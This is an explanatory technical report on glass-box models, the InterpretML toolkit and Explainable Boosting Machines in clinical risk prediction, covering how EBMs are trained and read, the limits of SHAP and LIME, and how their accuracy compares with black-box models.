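# Glass-box models and InterpretML in clinical decision support: what they show developers and whether they help clinicians

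## What is a glass-box model, and what does InterpretML provide?

A glass-box model, also called an inherently interpretable model, is a prediction model whose complete calculation is simple enough for a person to read. A black-box model, such as a deep neural network or a combination of hundreds of decision trees, is too complex to read directly. The difference matters in medicine because a model's estimate, such as a patient's risk of dying, can change how a doctor treats that patient. Microsoft released InterpretML, an open-source Python toolkit, in 2019. Developers use it to train glass-box models and to produce explanations of black-box ones.

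Suppose a hospital's model puts a newly admitted patient's risk of death at 25%, and three people ask why. The developer who trained the model wants to know whether the number reflects illness or a quirk of the hospital's records. A senior doctor, who has to approve the model before anyone uses it, mainly wants to know how it treats groups of patients, such as old people or people with kidney disease. The doctor at the bedside has a few minutes to decide whether the patient needs intensive care, and wants to know which of the patient's findings produced the 25%.

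The developer and the senior doctor mostly need a global explanation, which describes the model's behaviour across all patients. The bedside doctor needs a local explanation, which explains the model's prediction for one patient. InterpretML's *Getting Started* guide uses both terms and recommends global explanations for finding flaws such as racial bias.

Clinical decision support is software that gives clinicians information or advice about a particular patient when they are making a decision. Some of it is very simple, such as an alert that a patient is allergic to a drug. This report covers the kind that uses a prediction model.

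Developers usually summarise the accuracy of such a model with the AUC, the area under the ROC curve. This is the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1.0 means that the model ranks every such pair correctly. The AUC measures only ranking, so halving every predicted risk would leave it unchanged, even though a patient's 25% risk would become 12.5%.

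### The main families of glass-box models

The oldest glass-box models are linear and logistic regression. Both multiply each variable by a fixed weight and add up the results. Linear regression predicts a quantity, such as days in hospital, while logistic regression converts the total into a probability.

A point score is a regression simplified enough to calculate by hand, with few variables and whole-number weights. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) notes in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that physicians have developed hundreds of them. One of her examples, from criminal justice, has five items. A person released from prison gets one point for two or more earlier arrests and another for being aged 18 to 24. A total of two points corresponds to a 73.1% risk of arrest within three years.

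A decision tree reaches a prediction through a series of yes-or-no questions, each depending on the previous answer. A rule list applies rules in a fixed order, and the first one that fits determines the prediction. Rudin gives an example with three rules, which predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and anyone with more than three earlier offences. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. An algorithm found these rules in data from Florida, but they resemble rules a probation officer might write.

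Generalized additive models (GAMs) replace the fixed weights of regression with curves, one for each variable. The risk from age, for example, can stay flat until 60 and then climb. The prediction comes from the sum of the curves' values. InterpretML's best-known model, the Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM), is an additive model that learns its curves from many small decision trees and can include terms for pairs of variables.

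A model from one of these families can still be too complex to read. A tree can have 200 conditions, more than anyone can keep in mind, when five would have given the same accuracy. Rudin therefore treats interpretability as a matter of degree that also depends on the field, because radiologists and judges can follow different things.

### What SHAP and LIME do

A post-hoc explanation comes from applying a second method to a black-box model after training. The two best-known methods are LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, and SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017.

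LIME makes many slightly altered copies of the patient's data, for example with a higher age or a lower temperature. It runs each copy through the black-box model and records the output. It then fits a small linear model to those outputs, giving more weight to the copies that most resemble the real patient, and presents the linear model's coefficients as the explanation. The linear model approximates the black box in the neighbourhood of that one patient. The approximation depends on how wide a neighbourhood the developer chose and how the copies were altered, and some copies may describe patients who could not exist.

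SHAP uses Shapley values, a way to divide a joint payoff among the players in a game, which InterpretML's *Shapley Additive Explanations* page describes as a method of allocating credit. In SHAP, the players are the patient's variables, and the payoff is the difference between this patient's prediction and a reference prediction, usually an average one. For each variable, SHAP averages the change in the prediction when that variable enters the calculation, across the possible orders of entry. With many variables there are too many orders to compute, so the software often estimates the average.

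A correct SHAP value can still mislead. Suppose a black-box model predicts a 25% risk for patients who have both low blood pressure and high blood urea (a sign of failing kidneys), and 5% for everyone else. To explain the prediction for a patient with both, SHAP can start from a patient with neither and add the two findings one at a time, in each possible order. In either order, the first finding leaves the prediction at 5% and the second raises it by 20 percentage points, so each finding is credited with an average of 10 points. A doctor who took these values for the model's calculation would expect the predicted risk to fall to 15% once the blood pressure was back to normal, but the model would return 5%.

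SHAP describes a black-box model's prediction as a sum, although the model does not calculate it as one. In *Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models*, Tan, Hooker and colleagues (2018) compared four kinds of additive explanation, including Shapley values, and found that they characterise the non-additive parts of a black-box model differently. Two careful analysts using different methods can therefore explain the same model differently.

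### Rudin's argument, and a reply

Rudin thinks that people who make high-stakes decisions should not depend on methods of this sort. She argues that an explanation that reproduced the black-box model perfectly would be the same function as the model, so nobody would need the black box. Any separate explanation must therefore be wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the model 90% of the time, the user cannot tell whether the case at hand falls in the remaining 10%, and so, in her view, can trust neither the explanation nor the model.

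The last step goes too far, because a hospital can have good grounds for trusting a model from its record on past patients, whatever the quality of the explanation. The rest of the argument holds, and Rudin adds that even an approximation that matched every prediction might not show how the original model works. Her example is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race mattered in the linear model, and concluded that race mattered in COMPAS. But age and criminal history correlate with race in such data, so an approximation can rely on race even when the original does not. Rudin would rather call these approximations "summaries of predictions" than explanations.

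Rudin also has practical objections to black boxes. People who use a risk score often know something that is not in the database, and with a black box they cannot tell whether to adjust for it. COMPAS ignores how serious the current crime is, and Rudin suspects that many judges do not know this. A doctor who has just learned that a patient stopped taking a heart drug last week would likewise not know whether to adjust a black-box score. She also objects that COMPAS needs more than 130 inputs, so if 1% of entries are mistyped, over half of all forms contain at least one error. This is a fair objection to long forms, but it applies equally to a glass-box model with 130 inputs.

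By Rudin's own account, post-hoc explanations can catch some serious faults. Zech and colleagues found that their neural network for chest X-rays was picking up the word "portable" on the image, which describes the equipment rather than the patient's lungs. Rudin writes that an interpretable model "or even an explainable model" would have revealed this.

She therefore proposes two policies. Under the stronger one, nobody could deploy a black-box model for certain high-stakes decisions where an equally accurate interpretable model exists. Under the weaker one, anyone introducing a black box would have to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. Both rest on her claim that interpretable models often lose negligible accuracy when the data consist of meaningful variables in a table. She concedes that these models can take more computing and expert time to build. In *Pushing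 the Boundaries of Interpretability*, Liyanage and Thayasivam (2025) still draw much the same contrast: LIME and SHAP give approximations that can mislead, whereas a glass-box model's explanation matches its internal logic exactly.

A glass-box model's exact explanation shows how the model reached its prediction, but that may not help a doctor. Rudin herself notes that "explanation" in this field means an understanding of how a model works, as opposed to how the world works. Suppose a glass-box model adds to a patient's predicted risk because someone ordered a blood-gas test. The doctor can read off the exact amount, but doctors order that test when they are already worried, so the added risk only reflects a colleague's worry and the doctor learns nothing about what to treat. Rudin's paper does not establish how often a readable calculation gives a doctor a useful reason, because she argues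 from logic, cases and her experience of building models, and reports no experiment in which people decided better with a glass-box model.

### What InterpretML contains

Rudin also complained that machine-learning toolkits offered few useful interfaces for interpretable methods. InterpretML is one answer to that complaint. Samuel Jenkins, Harsha Nori, Paul Koch and Rich Caruana created it at Microsoft, which made it public in May 2019, the date of Open Source For You's *Microsoft Open-Sources lnterpretML for Solving AI Black Box Problem* (2019). Its MIT licence lets anyone use and change the code without charge. Nori, Jenkins and colleagues' *InterpretML* (2019), a short paper by the four creators, describes the package and presents the first implementation of the EBM.

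InterpretML provides both glass-box models and tools for explaining black-box models. According to its documentation, the glass-box models are now EBMs, linear and logistic regression, decision trees, and a newer method that builds its curves from straight segments. A rule-list learner still appears in the project's README but no longer in the list of available functions. For black-box models, the package offers SHAP, LIME and two simpler tools: partial dependence, which plots the average prediction as one variable changes, and Morris sensitivity analysis, which changes the inputs one at a time to see which affect the output most.

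The two halves of InterpretML share a set of commands modelled on scikit-learn, a Python library that most developers in the field already know. A developer trains a model with one command, requests a global explanation with another and a local one with a third, and can swap an EBM for a logistic regression without rewriting the rest of the code. Nori and colleagues wanted to make methods easy to compare, since each has its own weaknesses. Microsoft's release announcement, *Creating AI glass boxes*, suggests that developers can judge how far to trust an explanation by checking whether several methods agree. This check has limits because two approximate explanations can share the same fault.

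InterpretML shows the results as interactive plots. The global explanation of an EBM opens with a ranking of the variables by importance, and the developer can then open the curve for each one. Nori and colleagues illustrate this with US census data on who earns more than $50,000 a year, where the curve for age climbs steeply between 20 and 50. The local explanation is a bar chart for one person, showing how much each variable added to or subtracted from the prediction. In their example, income from capital gains outweighs everything else. For an EBM, the bars show the numbers that the model adds up, which is why InterpretML's home page calls the explanations of glass-box models "lossless". The package draws similar bars for SHAP, but those are not guaranteed to be lossless.

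The project is still active. In May 2026, the newest version listed on piwheels' *interpret-core* page was 0.7.8, released on 17 March 2026 as the fourth release of that year. The team also maintains *interpret* (2026), a version for R, a programming language popular with statisticians. Jenkins, Nori and colleagues updated it in the same month.

InterpretML is a toolkit for developing models, not a clinical product. Its home page lists data scientists, business leaders, and people who validate and audit models among its intended users, but does not mention clinicians. To show an EBM's output to doctors, a hospital would have to connect the model to its patient records, design the screen, test the predictions on its own patients, and follow any rules that apply to medical software. Published "EBM studies" in medicine are therefore studies of individual models built with the toolkit, each with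 its own data and faults.

### Reviewing a model once, or explaining every prediction

The three people who asked about the 25% would use a glass-box model in two different ways. The developer and the senior doctor review it once, before anyone relies on it, and perhaps again after an update. They can spend hours on the global plots and consult colleagues, and if they find something wrong they can remove a variable, redraw a curve or reject the model. Any repair they make benefits every later patient, even if the doctors on the ward never see the plots.

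At the bedside, the explanation comes with each prediction. The doctor reading it has little time and can only follow the estimate or set it aside, not change the model. The explanation is worth showing if it leads the doctor to follow good estimates and set aside bad ones more often than the number alone would. A hospital could get excellent results from review and none from bedside explanations, or the reverse, so we can't infer much about one use from evidence for the other.

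In its announcement, Microsoft does not distinguish between reviewing a model and using it in daily work. The company says that data scientists who understand a model can debug it, which is a claim about review. It also says that doctors and judges who trust their models "can make better decisions", which is a much less certain claim about daily use. More trust improves decisions when the model is right about the patient, but it makes them worse when users follow mistaken advice, which researchers call over-reliance.

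## How does an Explainable Boosting Machine learn and calculate a patient's risk?

An EBM arrives at a risk such as the 25% in the earlier example by simple arithmetic. It looks up one number for each of the patient's findings, adds these numbers to a fixed starting value, and converts the total into a probability. Training fills in the lookup tables. InterpretML's *Explainable Boosting Machine* page gives the formula as:

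g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here y is the outcome, 1 if the patient dies and 0 if the patient survives. E[y] is the expected value of y for a patient with these findings, which equals the probability of death, p, because y is either 0 or 1. Each xᵢ is one variable, such as age, and the function fᵢ turns its value into a contribution. The graph of fᵢ is the variable's shape function, which some medical papers, such as *Development and validation of an interpretable 3 day intensive care unit readmission*, call a risk function. The interaction term fᵢⱼ gives a contribution for two variables together. The intercept, β₀, is the starting value for every patient.

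The remaining symbol, g, is the link function. For yes-or-no outcomes, it converts the probability p into log-odds, ln(p/(1−p)), because a sum can be any number but a probability must lie between 0 and 1. A 25% risk, for example, is odds of 1 to 3, so its log-odds are ln(1/3), or about −1.10. A 50% risk has log-odds of zero, and smaller risks have negative log-odds. The model converts a total s back to a probability with p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). When the outcome is a quantity, such as days in hospital, the default EBM uses the total itself as the prediction.

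### One patient, step by step

Hegselmann, Volkert and colleagues (2020), in *An Evaluation of the Doctor-Interpretability of Generalized Additive Models with Interactions*, trained a model of this form on intensive-care stays at a Boston hospital, with the older research code whose algorithm the EBM reimplements. The model uses data from the first 48 hours of a stay to predict death in hospital. Its intercept is −2.48, which corresponds to a risk of 7.7%. The contributions in the table below are invented, and any term not shown contributes zero.

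| Term | Contribution | Total so far | Risk at that total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept (published) | | −2.48 | 7.7% |
| Age (invented) | +1.10 | −1.38 | 20.1% |
| Respiratory rate (invented) | +0.60 | −0.78 | 31.4% |
| Coma score (invented) | −0.30 | −1.08 | 25.4% |

The patient's predicted risk is 25.4%. Without the respiratory term, the total would be −1.68 and the risk 15.7%, so the term adds 9.6 percentage points. For a second patient with the same respiratory rate and nothing else out of the ordinary, the same +0.60 raises the risk from 7.7% to 13.2%, an increase of 5.5 points. In both cases, the term multiplies the odds of death by e^0.60, or about 1.8, but this changes the probability more when the risk is closer to 50%.

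Even for one patient, how many percentage points a feature adds or subtracts depends on the order of the calculation. In the table, respiratory rate raises the risk by 11.3 points, from 20.1% to 31.4%, because the coma score, which lowers the total, has not yet been added. A hospital that wants to show doctors percentage points must therefore choose an order or a reference patient, and loses some exactness. The contributions are fixed only in log-odds, which are less familiar to most people. Even specialists can mislabel the scale. Hegselmann and colleagues gave doctors a questionnaire that called it "log10-odds", but −2.48 gives a risk of 7.7% only with natural logarithms. With base-10 logarithms it would give about 0.3%.

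The model adds an interaction term to the sum in the same way. *Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions* (2026), a paper on ground movement in earthquakes, gives an example with an intercept of zero. The first variable contributes −0.36, the second +0.13 and the pair +0.25. The total is +0.02, or a probability of 50.5%, although the paper reports −0.02 and 49.5% because of a sign error. Without the pair's contribution, the total would be −0.23, or about 44%.

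An EBM's local explanation is exact because its bars are the terms of this sum. InterpretML's *ExplainableBoostingRegressor* page states that adding a patient's term scores to the intercept and reversing the link gives the model's prediction. Someone with the lookup tables and a calculator could check the result. Since the terms are separate, a developer can also delete one without retraining the others.

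The contributions add up exactly to the patient's risk score, but two variables that carry the same information can divide a contribution between them in a confusing way. The model of Hegselmann and colleagues included both the total score on the Glasgow Coma Scale, which measures how conscious a patient is, and the separate scores that make up that total, each with its own curve. To see how much a patient's coma mattered, a doctor would have had to add several bars together.

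### Training the curves

Training begins by grouping each variable's values into bins. For a numerical variable, the software places cut points so that every bin holds roughly the same number of patients. The default limit is 1,024 bins, according to InterpretML's *Hyperparameters* page, but age in whole years needs only about a hundred. A categorical variable, such as type of admission, normally gets one bin for each category. Every variable also has a bin for missing values and another for values the model cannot place, such as a category that never occurred in training.

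At first all the curves are flat at zero, so every patient has the same predicted risk, say 8%. The software subtracts this risk from each patient's outcome, counting death as 1 and survival as 0, so the error is 0.92 for a patient who died and −0.08 for one who survived. It then fits a small decision tree to these errors, using only one variable. By default the tree has two leaves, so it splits the patients once. If the variable is age, the tree might separate patients over 70 from the rest, because more than 8% of the older patients died.

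Suppose a tree fitted to the current errors would raise the log-odds of patients over 70 by 0.80. The software multiplies this by the learning rate, which is 0.015 by default, and so raises the age curve by only 0.012 for these patients. It then updates every patient's prediction, recalculates the errors, and fits the next tree using another variable. After using every variable, it starts again with the first. The software keeps 15% of the patients out of this process and stops when 100 more rounds don't improve its predictions for them.

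The steps are small because medical variables overlap. Blood urea and creatinine, for example, both rise when the kidneys fail. If the steps were large, whichever variable came first would explain most of the deaths and leave little for the other to explain. Taking small steps on each variable in turn splits the effect between them, and Nori and colleagues write that the order of the variables then doesn't matter.

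Since version 0.5.1, released in February 2024, InterpretML has by default mixed the rotation with "greedy" steps, which update whichever variable would improve the predictions most. Training also begins with heavily restrained rounds that give each curve a smooth basic shape. According to InterpretML, these changes can improve accuracy but may alter the curves. A hospital that retrains a 2022 model with the current software could therefore see different curves even if its patients have not changed.

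Each tree uses only one variable, so the software can add up all the trees for a given variable. A tree for age, for example, gives one number to everyone below its cut and another to everyone above it. Thousands of these trees add up to a single number for each bin, and these numbers form the lookup table. The software can then discard the trees.

By default, the software repeats the whole procedure 14 times, each time on a different random selection of the patients, and averages the 14 tables. InterpretML calls these repetitions outer bags. Averaging removes some of the bumps caused by a few unusual patients. InterpretML can also average over random selections within each step, but this option is off by default because the recommended setting makes training about 20 times slower.

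### Choosing pairs of variables

With single-variable curves alone, low blood pressure adds the same amount to the log-odds of a 30-year-old and an 80-year-old. If low blood pressure is more dangerous at 80, the model needs an interaction term for age and blood pressure. Finding the interactions that matter is difficult because there are so many possible pairs. The 34 variables used by Hegselmann and colleagues can form 561.

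After training the curves, InterpretML ranks pairs of variables with a screening method called FAST. For each pair, FAST divides the grid of values into four quadrants, with one cut on each variable, and measures how much the remaining error falls if each quadrant gets its own constant. InterpretML keeps the highest-ranking pairs and trains them in small steps as before, with trees that can use both variables. It uses at most 64 bins per variable for pairs, which limits the training time and puts more patients in each cell of the grid.

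### Purification

Including pairs of variables in the model makes the single-variable curves ambiguous. Van Ness, Bosschieter and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable Survival Analysis for Heart Failure Risk Prediction*, point out that an effect could be shifted between a variable's own curve and its pairs without changing any prediction. Two models could then give every patient the same risk but show different curves for age. Purification removes this ambiguity by moving as much of the effect as possible from the pairs into the single-variable curves.

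Suppose the grid for age and blood pressure gives +0.6 to old patients with low pressure, +0.2 to old patients with normal pressure, and zero to young patients, and that the four groups are equally large. The grid then gives old patients an average of +0.4, which purification moves into the age curve. It then moves the remaining blood pressure averages, +0.1 for low pressure and −0.1 for normal pressure, into the blood pressure curve.

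| Group | Grid before | Moved to age curve | Moved to pressure curve | Grid after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old, low pressure | +0.6 | +0.4 | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| Old, normal pressure | +0.2 | +0.4 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Young, low pressure | 0 | 0 | +0.1 | −0.1 |
| Young, normal pressure | 0 | 0 | −0.1 | +0.1 |

In each row, the last three numbers add up to the first, so no patient's risk has changed. When the groups differ in size, correcting the columns can move the row averages away from zero again. The algorithm in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* (2019) therefore repeats the two corrections until every row and every column averages zero. *Using Model-Based Trees with Boosting to Fit Low-Order Functional ANOVA Models* (2022) describes another method, which fits two single-variable curves to the pair's output, subtracts them from the pair and adds them to the main curves.

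When a variable also belongs to a pair, its purified curve shows only part of its effect. If the old patient's blood pressure returns to normal, the total falls by 0.4, of which 0.2 comes from the pressure curve and 0.2 from the grid. The averages also depend on the patients in the training data, so a hospital with many more old patients would get slightly different curves from the same underlying function.

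### How to read a shape function

*Missing Values and Imputation in Healthcare Data* (Chen, Tan and colleagues, 2023) shows a curve for the P/F ratio, a measure of how well oxygen reaches the blood, from an EBM that predicts death in intensive care. The curve gives the contribution, in log-odds, of each value of the ratio. Low ratios make a large positive contribution, and patients with a ratio near 1,000 have a low risk.

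Zero on the vertical axis marks the average contribution among the training patients. The software centres each curve this way because its height would otherwise be arbitrary. Adding 1 to the whole age curve and subtracting 1 from the intercept would leave every prediction the same. A contribution of zero therefore doesn't mean that a value is healthy. In the worked example, the patient's coma score contributes −0.30 because the model associates it with a lower risk than that of the average intensive-care patient, who may be heavily sedated. The difference between two points on a curve is usually easier to interpret than the height of either one.

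Below the curve, InterpretML draws a histogram of how many training patients had each value. Where the histogram is empty, no training data supports the curve. Chen and colleagues found an example in a model of deaths from pneumonia. Its curve for heart rate added 0.22 to the log-odds of death for everyone between 38 and 125 beats per minute, a range that includes most healthy people. The dataset contained no recorded heart rates in that range, so the software had filled the gap between the very slow and very fast rates. Heart rate was missing for 91% of patients, apparently because staff had not recorded normal values, and the dataset listed it as zero.

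Values outside the range of the training data have a similar problem. The model puts them in the nearest end bin, so a patient whose temperature is higher than any in the training data gets the same contribution as patients in the top bin. Hegselmann and colleagues also found that the end bins could be wide and give outliers risks that made little sense. They removed 157 implausible measurements, which may have come from typing errors and would have stretched the axes.

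Missing values get their own bin, and its contribution to the risk can be informative. If values were missing purely by chance, the patients without them would resemble everyone else, and the bin's contribution should be close to zero. Chen and colleagues turned this into a statistical test. In one example, they found that values for bilirubin, a substance that builds up in liver disease, were not missing by chance. This is probably because doctors measure bilirubin only in some patients.

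InterpretML's standard plots may leave out the bin for missing values. *EBM Internals*, InterpretML's guide to how the software stores a model, warns that the plots do not display these values. In its toy example, the first variable's missing bin has a score of 13.0, the largest in its table, but a developer would not see it on the plot. The guide suggests either looking up the score or coding missing values as an extreme number, such as −1000, so that they appear on the graph. Without one of these steps, the model is not fully a glass box for patients with missing results.

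The error bars around a curve show how much it varied between the outer bags. In *Interpretable Predictive Models to Understand Risk Factors for Maternal and Fetal Outcomes* (Bosschieter, Xu and colleagues, 2023), for example, they are the standard deviations across 25 repetitions. Wide bars are a good reason to distrust that part of the curve, but the curve can still be wrong where the bars are narrow, because all the repetitions draw on the same patients and would learn the same recording error.

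Fang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines*, call the usual method "only heuristically justified" and propose a replacement. They want to estimate how much the curve would change if someone collected a new dataset and retrained the model. Their version of the algorithm takes a running average of the trees, whereas an ordinary EBM adds them up. This makes the curves settle towards a limit with known statistical properties, which they use to derive a confidence interval for each curve. The time needed to calculate an interval depends on the number of bins, not the size of the dataset. The main theory assumes a numerical outcome and smooth single-variable curves with no pairs, so it does not directly cover a mortality model like the one in the worked example.

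Every EBM curve is a staircase, so small steps have no particular meaning, but a large jump needs an explanation. In Bosschieter and colleagues' model for predicting preterm pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure during pregnancy, the curve for body-mass index is smooth in some regions and jumps in others. They presume that clinical interventions caused the jumps. If doctors begin a treatment at a certain threshold, the outcome can change abruptly there even when the underlying biology does not. A few unusual patients in one bin can also cause a jump, which the histogram and error bars will often reveal. The plot alone cannot separate the effect of a treatment from that of the disease, and even experienced developers misread such curves.

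Interaction terms appear as coloured grids, with one variable on each axis and colour showing the contribution. Hegselmann and colleagues found these harder to judge. Many were so faint that the highest and lowest points were difficult to find, partly because the team used the same colour scale for all the plots.

### What an EBM can take as input

An EBM needs a table with one row per patient, in which each column means the same thing for everyone. A chest X-ray does not fit this format, because the same pixel can show lung in one patient and rib in the next, so a curve relating that pixel's brightness to risk would be useless. Free text has the same problem, because the word "pneumonia" in a doctor's note has the opposite meaning when it follows "no sign of". A second model can turn the image or the note into a usable variable, such as the probability of pneumonia. That second model will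 usually be a black box, and the EBM's explanation will cover only how the EBM uses its output.

Hourly measurements must be summarized before the model can use them. Hegselmann and colleagues replaced the 48-hour record of each of 17 measurements with its mean and standard deviation, which produced their 34 variables. These summaries discard the direction of change. A patient whose blood pressure falls steadily for two days can have the same mean and standard deviation as one whose pressure rises steadily, and the model could not distinguish between them. A developer could add the slope as another variable, but that would add another curve to read.

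Many medical questions concern when something happens, but an ordinary EBM cannot use the incomplete records of patients who leave a study before anyone knows the answer. In a study of heart failure with more than 360,000 patients, Van Ness and colleagues solved this by rearranging the data. For each moment when a patient developed heart failure, they created a row labelled 1 for that patient and rows labelled 0 for a random sample of the patients who were still free of it. They added the time to each row as a variable. A patient who left after three years contributes rows only for those three years. The EBM learns the risk at each moment, and the researchers combine these risks into a curve of the chance of remaining free of heart failure.

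### Settings and recent changes

A developer can train an EBM without choosing any settings. The table shows the current defaults for yes-or-no outcomes on InterpretML's page of recommendations.

| Setting | Default | Effect of a higher value |
|---|---|---|
| Bins per variable | 1,024 | Finer detail in the curves, with steps that can be too narrow to see |
| Bins per variable in a pair | 64 | Finer grids, much longer training |
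| Number of pairs | 3 × the number of variables | Usually better accuracy, more grids to read |
| Learning rate | 0.015 | Larger steps, with an effect on accuracy that varies between datasets |
| Leaves per tree | 2 | Better fit to sharp transitions, often worse for smooth curves |
| Outer bags | 14 | Longer training, with no visible benefit above 14 |

The number of pairs probably matters most to whoever reviews the model. According to the release notes in Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of interpret*, the default was zero until January 2021, when it became ten, and the developers raised it again in June 2025. With 34 variables, the present default produces 102 grids on top of the 34 curves. Hegselmann and colleagues kept only 34 grids so that people could check the model in a reasonable time. InterpretML's guidance is to choose the number with readability in mind, possibly by training more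 pairs than needed and then dropping the least important. The software also accepts terms for three or more variables, but only if the developer requests them. According to the release notes, these terms keep the local explanation exact but lose the exact global one, since nobody can draw a three-way table as a single flat grid.

Bins can also be too narrow to display. Hegselmann and colleagues had this problem with a limit of 256 bins and recommended using fewer. InterpretML's limit is now four times as high, although the newer smoothing rounds may offset some of the resulting jaggedness.

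Most changes to the software since the start of 2025 have been small. In January 2025, the developers added a final step that recalculates the intercept after the other terms, and new ways to handle missing values during training. In March 2025, they made the two-leaf tree the default for yes-or-no outcomes. A year later, *github interpretml/interpret v0.7.7* (2026) announced faster predictions, especially when the model handles one case at a time, as it normally would in a bedside system.

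Adjusting the settings seems to do little for accuracy. Liyanage and Thayasivam used an automatic search to tune EBMs on three public datasets, and the AUC changed by less than 0.002 on each, falling slightly on the heart-disease data. Tuning can change the curves far more than the accuracy. In a second search, on census income data, they penalised settings that made the model predict high incomes at different rates for men and women. Sex dropped from the fourth most important variable to the tenth, while the AUC stayed at about 0.93. A developer who compared the two models by AUC alone would have had almost no reason to prefer one, even though the models differ in how they treat men and women.

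## Is a glass-box model less accurate than a black-box model?

On tables of clinical variables, a good glass-box model is usually almost as accurate as the best black-box model, and sometimes just as accurate. It can lose accuracy when developers make it small enough for people to read in full. Images and free text are harder, because readable models for them mostly rely on a black box to prepare their inputs.

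### Tables of clinical variables

Hegselmann and colleagues trained their additive model of deaths in intensive care on a public benchmark so they could compare it with other researchers' published models. For each of the 17 measurements, the benchmark calculates six statistics over seven parts of the 48 hours, giving 714 variables. The best published neural network used the time series directly. The table gives the results on 3,236 stays kept out of training.

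| Model | Input | AUC | Uncertainty range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 714 variables | 0.848 | 0.828–0.868 |
| Neural network | Time series | 0.870 | 0.852–0.887 |
| Additive model | 714 variables | 0.872 | 0.853–0.889 |
| Logistic regression | 34 variables | 0.794 | 0.770–0.817 |
| Additive model with 34 pairs | 34 variables | 0.850 | 0.830–0.868 |

With all 714 variables, the additive model and the neural network performed equally well, since a difference of 0.002 is not meaningful when the ranges are this wide. The AUC fell to 0.850 in the smaller version for review, which used 34 variables and 34 pairs of variables. In 1,000 random pairs of a patient who died and a patient who survived, the smaller model would put about 22 more pairs in the wrong order than the full additive model. Almost all of this loss came from dropping variables, because the same 34 variables with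 every possible pair reached only 0.852. The small additive model still did as well as logistic regression with 714 variables, so letting the risk curve bend improved accuracy about as much as adding 680 variables.

Two years later, much the same team at Münster used an EBM to predict which patients would return to intensive care or die within three days of leaving it. In *Development and validation of an interpretable 3 day intensive care unit readmission*, the final EBM had 67 curves and an AUC of 0.680 ± 0.025. Gradient boosting, a black-box method that adds up many decision trees, reached 0.665 ± 0.036 with 1,423 variables. The ranges overlap, so neither model was clearly better. Logistic regression (0.587) and a neural network using the time series (0.594) did worse than both.

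The team also retrained the two leading models on newer records from the Boston hospital. Gradient boosting scored slightly higher there, at 0.772 against 0.760 for the EBM, although it had only the measurements that the EBM used and might have done better with more. The Münster result on its own is weaker evidence than the mortality result, because an AUC of 0.68 is low, and good and mediocre methods can score similarly when the data contain little information about the outcome.

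Simpler glass-box models can also be competitive with black-box models. *Retrieval-aligned Tabular Foundation Models Enable Robust Clinical Risk Prediction* (2026) includes scores for logistic regression and CatBoost, a widely used form of gradient boosting, on nine clinical classification tasks. Logistic regression scored higher on four of the tasks but 0.055 lower on a COVID-19 dataset.

Small gaps in accuracy on small datasets are weak evidence that one model is better than another. Liyanage and Thayasivam cite InterpretML's own benchmark on heart disease, where the EBM had an AUC of 0.898, logistic regression 0.895 and XGBoost, another form of gradient boosting, 0.851. When they trained the EBM themselves, its AUC was 0.887. The difference of 0.011 between the two EBM results is larger than the EBM's 0.003 lead over logistic regression in the benchmark.

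### A broader benchmark

*TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) compared 16 methods, including the EBM, on 51 datasets, most of them not medical. The team chose the datasets by hand from 1,053 candidates and ranked the methods by Elo rating, the system used in chess, in which a 400-point lead means winning about ten times out of eleven.

With default settings, the EBM was rated 1202, close to the gradient-boosting methods LightGBM (1206) and XGBoost (1229) but well below CatBoost (1432). Tuning and combining several versions of each method raised the EBM to 1292, LightGBM to 1532, and the top-ranked method, a neural network called RealMLP, to 1569. On these ratings, RealMLP would beat the EBM on about 83% of datasets, and the EBM would beat the best linear model on about 90%. The combined EBM is also harder to read than a single one, because a reviewer would have to go through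 all its versions. Paul Koch, one of InterpretML's creators, gave feedback on the benchmark, so poor use of the EBM probably does not explain its rank. One of the benchmark's authors also helped create RealMLP.

Elo ratings show which methods win more often, but not by how much. On a dataset about late debt payments, the tuned and combined EBM had an AUC of 0.865, against 0.867 for the best methods. On a dataset about the noise made by aircraft wings, the EBM's typical error was 1.94, against 1.07 for the best method. The noise presumably depends on several physical quantities acting together, which an EBM cannot fully capture with curves for single variables and terms for pairs. Across all 51 datasets, the best method for each had an error 14.4% lower than the EBM's on average. An improvement of that size would raise an AUC of 0.850 to about 0.872. The 14.4% figure overstates how much accuracy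 a hospital would lose by using an EBM, because the best method for each dataset was chosen after seeing the results.

### Tabular foundation models

The newest competitors are tabular foundation models, which are black-box neural networks that developers train in advance on many tables. A hospital can use models from the TabPFN and TabICL families without training them again. It supplies a table of past patients with known outcomes and adds the new patient, and the model predicts the new patient's outcome. *A Comparative Framework for Evaluating Foundation Models on Tabular Data* (Lotfian Delouee, In 't Veld and Schut, 2026) reports that the second version of TabPFN beat earlier methods on tables of up to 10,000 rows, and that TabPFN 3 can use up to a million rows.

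*TabBioMed* (2026) tested 21 models on 94 biomedical datasets, and at least one foundation model was among the top five on 88 of them. The model with the best average rank still averaged only about 8th out of 21, so if a hospital chose it, another model would often do better on the hospital's own data.

The advantage may also disappear on large hospital datasets. In *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026), the second version of TabPFN scored slightly higher than XGBoost on small diabetes and heart datasets (0.844 against 0.828 for diabetes). It scored clearly lower on two large intensive-care databases (0.773 against 0.819, and 0.741 against 0.792). The Münster EBM, also tested in intensive care, performed about as well as gradient boosting. These results predate any fair test of the million-row version, so they may not last.

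### When a readable model is too large to read

The full mortality model was a glass box in form, but it had 714 curves and more than 254,000 possible pairs. The doctors who reviewed the readmission model took about three minutes per plot. At that pace, reviewing the curves would take 36 hours, and reviewing the pairs would take more than six years of full-time work.

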